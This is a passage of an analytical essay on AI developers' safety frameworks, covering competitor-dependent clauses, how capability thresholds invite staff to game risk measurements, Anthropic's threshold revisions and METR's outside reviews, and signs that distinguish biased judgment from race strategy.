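Much of this disagreement is about why Anthropic's leaders would release a dangerous model. If they would do it out of excitement or wishful thinking, the old commitment protected them from a mistake and they should have kept it. If they would do it because a careless rival was about to do the same, the commitment was unlikely to last. Williams and Freund's suggestions would be useful in either case, because the company would give up relatively little by following them and wouldn't have to stop.

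### Other developers' clauses

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on its competitors. In April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

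Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was less specific. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them. Meta's framework from the same month took competitors into account differently. Its test was whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a model could count as less dangerous if people could already cause the same harm with existing tools.

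OpenAI's clause was the easiest for outsiders to check, because a release is public and OpenAI had to announce its response. Under Anthropic's second version, a competitor only had to be on track to pass a threshold, and judging that might depend on rumors about an unreleased model. Meta's approach did not require anyone to invoke a clause, because the risk Meta attributed to its own models could fall automatically as competitors released more capable ones.

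Clauses like these make commitments easier to keep, but they can also lower standards across the industry, as competition did among banks before 2008. If every developer may match its least careful rival, one careless release can loosen everyone's rules. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the competitor limits this effect, but only if people can compare the two sets of safeguards.

### How a threshold moves the pressure

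Before a company sets a threshold, someone who wants to launch can argue that the danger is acceptable. After it sets one, the easiest way to launch is to find that the model hasn't reached the threshold. Staff can switch to a different test, repeat the same one, or interpret a borderline result generously. Suppose a model is above the threshold, but random variation gives it a 20% chance of scoring below it on any one test. If staff run the test three times and use the lowest score, the chance that the model passes rises to 49%.

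The earlier comparison of rules and discretion assumed that pressure could not influence the test. If pressure shifts the test reading by *m* toward release, the rule's expected loss grows by *m*²/40. In the example where the pressure on the team was 3 and the maximum test error was 4, the rule does worse than discretion once *m* exceeds about 1.9. So a company would have done better without the rule if more than about two-thirds of the pressure shifted its measurements instead of its decision.

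Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much room a rule can leave for judgment. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, which was then the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, based on AI doubling the pace of progress.

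The timing looks suspicious, but Karnofsky had been working on the rewrite for a year. Anthropic had also responded to its uncertainty by promising a report on sabotage risk for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It clarified the new threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if AI is greatly speeding up research but other obstacles keep the overall pace from rising. That may be a sensible definition, but each revision gives people who don't want to cross a threshold another chance to move it.

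An outside evaluator can help. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had seen confidential data, but this did not settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR found most informative out of the public version, saying that it could help other developers move faster. The race therefore makes the measurements harder for the public to check, in addition to putting pressure on them.

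According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic announced on November 10, in a filing for its share offering, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said, although it was uncertain, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

This fits Karnofsky's prediction that it would be easier to be honest about risks once the answer no longer forced a pause. But it is only one case, and companies that sell shares have legal reasons to disclose risks that they might otherwise play down. The new threshold also has less effect. Crossing it doesn't require Anthropic to stop, but does commit the company to measures such as better monitoring and, if it heavily redacts its risk report, an outside review.

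A company that wants both honest measurements and serious consequences could let someone who would not be harmed by a delay run the tests and interpret the results. It could also fix the number of test runs in advance and publish every result. Fixing the tests themselves is harder. Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance in 2024 because such tests might miss new dangers or trigger too early. It instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was well below each threshold. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is below the threshold, but it gives staff more to interpret.

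### Telling biased judgment from strategy

An early release alone can't show whether a company was biased or responding to its incentives. The table lists observations that could help.

| What to look at | Suggests impaired judgment | Suggests strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The company's estimate of the danger after a rival announces a launch | It falls without new evidence about the model | It stays the same, but the company accepts more risk |
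| The rules its leaders support when no launch is near | They are willing to bind themselves alone | They want a rule that also binds rivals |
| What happens once a rule binds every competitor | Staff keep pushing for early releases | The push for early releases weakens |
| How the decision varies with what is at stake | The company hurries even when a lead is worth little | It hurries only when a lead is worth a lot |
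| What staff privately think of a borderline result | They believe the reassuring interpretation, but independent reviewers reject it | They doubt the reassuring interpretation but use it anyway |
| What the leaders say months later | They would not make the same choice again | They would make the same choice again |

Staff's private beliefs are hard to observe, so the study of securitization managers looked at the managers' own home purchases. Leaders' later opinions are also unreliable, because people tend to defend their past decisions. The company's estimate of the danger is the most useful item in the table, because a rival's launch can change how much risk is worth taking but not what a model can do.

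Anthropic's record contains signs of both problems. Its leaders spent a year on a revision that made their strictest promises depend on competitors, and they support a law that would bind everyone, which suggests a race incentive. Karnofsky also felt pressure to reach reassuring conclusions about what the models could do. Such pressure can distort judgment, though he believes it had not yet done so. The commitment itself was partly responsible for this pressure, because an honest answer could require a pause, which gave a company with an incentive to race a reason to misread its own tests.
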